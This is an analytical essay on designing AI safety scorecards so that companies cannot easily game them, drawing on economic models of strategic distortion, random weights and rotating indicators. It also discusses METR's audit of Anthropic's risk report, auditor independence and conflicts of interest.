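Raters usually give the most weight to the indicators that best reflect quality. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, shows that this can be a mistake once companies respond to the score. In Ball's model, each indicator is the sum of a company's natural level and whatever it adds by distortion. Distorting an indicator by d costs the company d²/(2δ), where δ is its ability to distort that indicator. If the score gives the indicator a weight of b, one more point of distortion gains the company b and costs it d/δ. The company therefore stops at

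d = b × δ

Suppose a safety score gives published documents a weight of 0.5. A company with a small policy team has a δ of 10, and one with a large team has a δ of 40. They inflate their document scores by 5 and 20 points, which adds 2.5 and 10 points to their totals. If the rater halves the weight to 0.25, they inflate their document scores by 2.5 and 10 points, which adds about 0.6 and 2.5 to their totals. The larger team's unfair advantage falls from 7.5 points to about 1.9, a quarter of what it was, because each company inflates its document score half as much and each inflated point counts half as much.

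If both companies had a δ of 25, each would add the same 12.5 points to its document score, and a reader who expected this could subtract them. Distortion misleads readers because some companies are better at it than others, and nobody outside knows which. Ball finds that the most accurate score gives some indicators less weight than readers would if they saw the figures themselves, and gives others more weight so that the score stays right on average. It cuts an indicator's weight further if companies differ more in how well they can distort it. More surprisingly, it also does so if the indicator reflects quality more closely, because readers would otherwise rely on it heavily and companies would have more reason to distort it.

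Such a score can also lead to better decisions than publishing every indicator, even though readers with all the figures could calculate the same score. If companies believed that readers would give the documents little weight, they would stop inflating them. But the documents would then become informative again, and readers would want to use them. Companies foresee this and keep inflating. A reader who sees only the score cannot give the documents more weight, because their contribution is mixed in with everything else.

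This is an argument against just publishing a list of indicators, but it depends on assumptions that real raters often fail to meet. Ball's model assumes an honest rater who wants readers to decide correctly. World Bank staff altered the Doing Business data, and a score whose parts nobody can see would have made that easier to hide. The model also assumes that the rater knows how widely the ability to distort varies, and that a company's true quality is fixed, so the best score is the one that predicts it most accurately. But FLI also wants companies to improve, which could justify a heavy weight on safeguards even if some companies exaggerate theirs.

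Some evidence suggests that planning for distortion helps in practice. Ball cites a field experiment in which Björkegren and colleagues estimated how people would manipulate a decision rule, then designed a rule that allowed for it. Their rule did better than one that ignored manipulation. But they committed themselves to the decisions as well as the score, which Ball's theory predicts works better than committing to the score alone. FLI cannot commit customers or regulators to decisions based on its scores.

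FLI could still ask its reviewers to give less credit for documents and more for tests by outsiders. It publishes its evidence in full, so a determined reader could restore the credit for documents, though most people who see a C+ in the news will not try.

### Keeping the weights secret

Some raters might prefer to hide the weights. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when hiding the weights is the right choice. In their model, someone divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier, but the person setting the reward does not. If the reward is a published weighted total, people who find the first task easier and people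 who find the second easier will not all work on both tasks, even if everyone can choose from a menu of formulas. As a remedy, the paper studies announcing two sets of weights and choosing between them at random.

Suppose a company has ten units of effort. Each unit adds either 10 points to its testing score or 9 points to its security score. The rater either weights the two scores equally or tosses a coin to decide which gets a weight of 0.8 and which gets 0.2.

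| Company's choice | Equal weights | Testing gets 0.8 | Security gets 0.8 | Average of the two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on testing | 50 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Half on each | 47.5 | 49 | 46 | 47.5 |

With equal weights, the company neglects security. With the coin toss, neglecting security still gives a higher score on average, but the company risks a score of 20. If it dislikes risk enough, it will give up 2.5 points on average to be sure of at least 46.

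Ball also considered random weights and proved that a random linear score cannot beat the best fixed one. The companies in Ball's model care only about the average outcome, so they respond to the average weight. If a weight is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, they distort as much as they would at 0.5, and the random draw only adds noise. In the table, such a company would still put everything into testing. The two papers also judge scores by different standards. Ball wants a score that accurately predicts a fixed quality, whereas Ederer and colleagues want useful work on both tasks and value it enough to accept the extra risk that random weights impose.

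It is unclear which description fits an AI developer. A company that depends on a reputation for safety may well make sacrifices to avoid the risk of a bad surprise, while a company just below a cut-off may welcome the risk. xAI was 0.05 points short of a D- in the 2026 index, so a gamble that moved its score up or down by 0.1 would have given it a chance of passing and done it little harm if the score fell.

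The gap in effort matters more. Ederer and colleagues find that random weights work best when one task is only slightly easier than the other. If the policy and the safeguards in the four-indicator example were the only two indicators, safeguards would need more than eight-ninths of the weight before work on them raised the score more than the same effort spent on the policy. If a coin toss set that weight at 0.8 or 0.2, the company would still do best to work on the policy either way.

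Secrecy also forces a company that wants to improve to guess what the rater values. FLI compromises by publishing its questions but letting its reviewers decide the weights. According to Ederer and colleagues, U.S. News said in 2010 that it would reveal less about how it ranks law schools, whose deans had learned to exploit the method.

Outsiders also find it harder to catch a rater that favours someone. The rater can reduce this problem by giving the weights to a trusted third party before collecting any data and publishing them with the results. It would then have to draw new weights for the next edition.

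### Changing the questions

Raters can also change which indicators they use. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who studied England's star ratings for hospitals, proposed in 2004 that assessors choose measures less predictably, for much the same reason examiners keep their questions secret.

Suppose a rater publishes a pool of 60 indicators and draws 20 at random for each edition. A company that games one indicator has a one in three chance of earning credit for it, while real work that improves all 60 earns credit whichever 20 are drawn. On average, the company's score is the same as if the rater had used the whole pool, so 20 indicators give roughly the protection of 60 while the rater collects only a third of the data. This benefit comes from covering more indicators and does not depend on the company disliking risk, so Ball's result does not count against it. As with any long list, though,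 the protection disappears if one consultant can game most of the pool at once.

Drawing a new random set of indicators each time makes scores harder to compare over time. If a company's results across the pool have a standard deviation of 30 points, its average on 20 randomly drawn indicators will have a standard deviation of about 5.5. The change in that average between two independent draws will have a standard deviation of about 8, even if the company has done nothing in between. That would hide most real improvement over six months. FLI avoided the problem in 2026 by keeping nearly all its indicators.

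A rater could keep half the indicators fixed to track the trend and rotate the rest to help check whether that trend is credible. If a company's results improved by 20 points on the fixed half and not at all on the rotating half, the company probably prepared for the indicators it knew in advance.

The draw needs to be random, or at least follow a rule the rater announced beforehand. Otherwise a rater could choose changes for their effect on one party, as Simeon Djankov appears to have done with Azerbaijan. Even an innocent choice can do harm, as when FLI dropped the indicator that would have recorded companies' retreat from their promises to pause.

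Rotating items between editions works better for tests of AI models than for questions about companies. Testers can write new prompts for each edition and keep them private until testing ends, so developers can't raise their scores by training on the old ones. By contrast, there are only so many sensible questions to ask about whistleblowing, and a company either has a policy on it or does not.

### Publishing no total

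If a rater publishes only the separate results, as the World Bank now does with B-READY, a company has no official total to raise. For the AI Safety Index, this would remove the cut-offs between overall grades, such as the C+ cut-off that OpenAI fell below. Readers would instead see OpenAI's B- for Information Sharing and D+ for Existential Safety.

But outsiders can still calculate a total, as they did with B-READY, and theirs may be worse than an official one. In the table above, averaging the letter grades puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, whereas FLI's more precise figures put Z.ai narrowly ahead. Averaging the letters also gives Meta a score a fifth lower than the one based on FLI's figures.

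Many investors use ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Under a European Union regulation adopted in 2024, raters may publish separate scores for the three areas or combine them, but if they combine them, they must disclose how much weight each area gets. This lets investors see whether a polluting company earned its good rating through its governance, although it does not show them whether the governance score is accurate.

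### Letting outsiders check the evidence

AI developers' safety work leaves no outside record like the payroll data for nursing homes, so an auditor has to look inside the company. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this at Anthropic in 2026.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. It assessed how much AI had sped up the company's own research, because a developer whose models help to build their successors may have less time to make each one safe. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR was able to read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*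 (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

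The public report had therefore understated the acceleration, though it may have contained no false statement, since 1.97 is below 2. FLI and SaferAI rely on what companies publish or tell them, so neither could have noticed how much more doubtful the private version was.

An earlier review, METR (2026), found a plainer error. Anthropic had based part of its February 2026 report on a staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and question wording. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. A scorecard that gave credit for publishing a risk assessment would have given this report full credit, even though the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

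METR's work also shows how much control an audited company can keep. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could have helped other developers to speed up. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR controlled its conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered, but Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was published two weeks before the assessment. Anthropic made no redactions to the review, and the evaluators did not change their conclusions.

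Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise nobody can tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one, and a company can choose the lenient one. In Ball's model, by contrast, a score can work better when readers cannot see what went into it. Ball assumes a trustworthy rater, while Cotra, who works with METR, wants outsiders to be able to check whether the evaluator deserves their trust. Cotra's concern seems more pressing for an AI scorecard, since the raters have only a short track record.

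Cotra also doubts that there is much to audit yet. Companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. METR had no standard for measuring acceleration comparable to the accounting standards used to check a balance sheet. Its main estimate relied partly on another composite score, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability benchmarks. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was about double the earlier rate, and it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. AP (2026) led its report with the figure of about two. Audits can therefore also produce headline numbers that leave out the uncertainty.

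The work also took a lot of staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, including about fifteen interviews. At that rate, answering the same single question for all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take nearly five person-years.

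A rater could instead audit a few companies at random, as long as the penalty for lying was large enough. Suppose a false answer adds 10 points, the rater audits one company in nine, and every audit uncovers the lie. A company that lies keeps its 10 points eight times out of nine, so the penalty when it is caught has to exceed 80 points for lying to lower its score on average. Auditing one company in three would reduce that threshold to 20 points. The US government does something similar when it cuts a nursing home to one star for quality measures after a failed audit of schizophrenia diagnoses.

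FLI could audit companies only with their consent, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to give it. But a law that Illinois passed in July 2026 is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Raters could then give more credit for what an auditor had confirmed than for what a company merely said.

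If the auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company with vague promises will pass more easily than one with firm promises. FLI and SaferAI could offset this by continuing to grade the promises themselves.

### Separating ratings from advice

Both the World Bank and QS sold advice to the organisations they rated. The EU regulation on ESG ratings forbids raters from consulting for investors or companies, auditing, or issuing credit ratings. A separate company in the same group can still do this work, so the rule does not remove every financial interest.

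Under the ban, analysts no longer work for the business that sells the advice, so they are less likely to favour its clients. Raters also lose income and some contact with the companies they assess. The ban would not have prevented the change to China's rank in Doing Business, which staff made while the World Bank was asking its members for capital, because raters can also have reasons to please someone who is not a customer.

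Similarly, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company's evaluators should hold no shares in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Not every evaluator can work unpaid. If developers choose and pay the auditors that Illinois requires, the auditors will have a financial incentive to please them. Funding audits through a levy on all large developers and having a regulator assign the auditors would avoid this.

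The question also arises, in a milder form, with AI scorecards. SaferAI, which helped write G42's safety framework, could have left the company out of its ranking or asked another organisation to score it. FLI advises every company on how to raise its grade, but it publishes the advice, so competitors can read it and anyone can compare it with the grades in the next edition.
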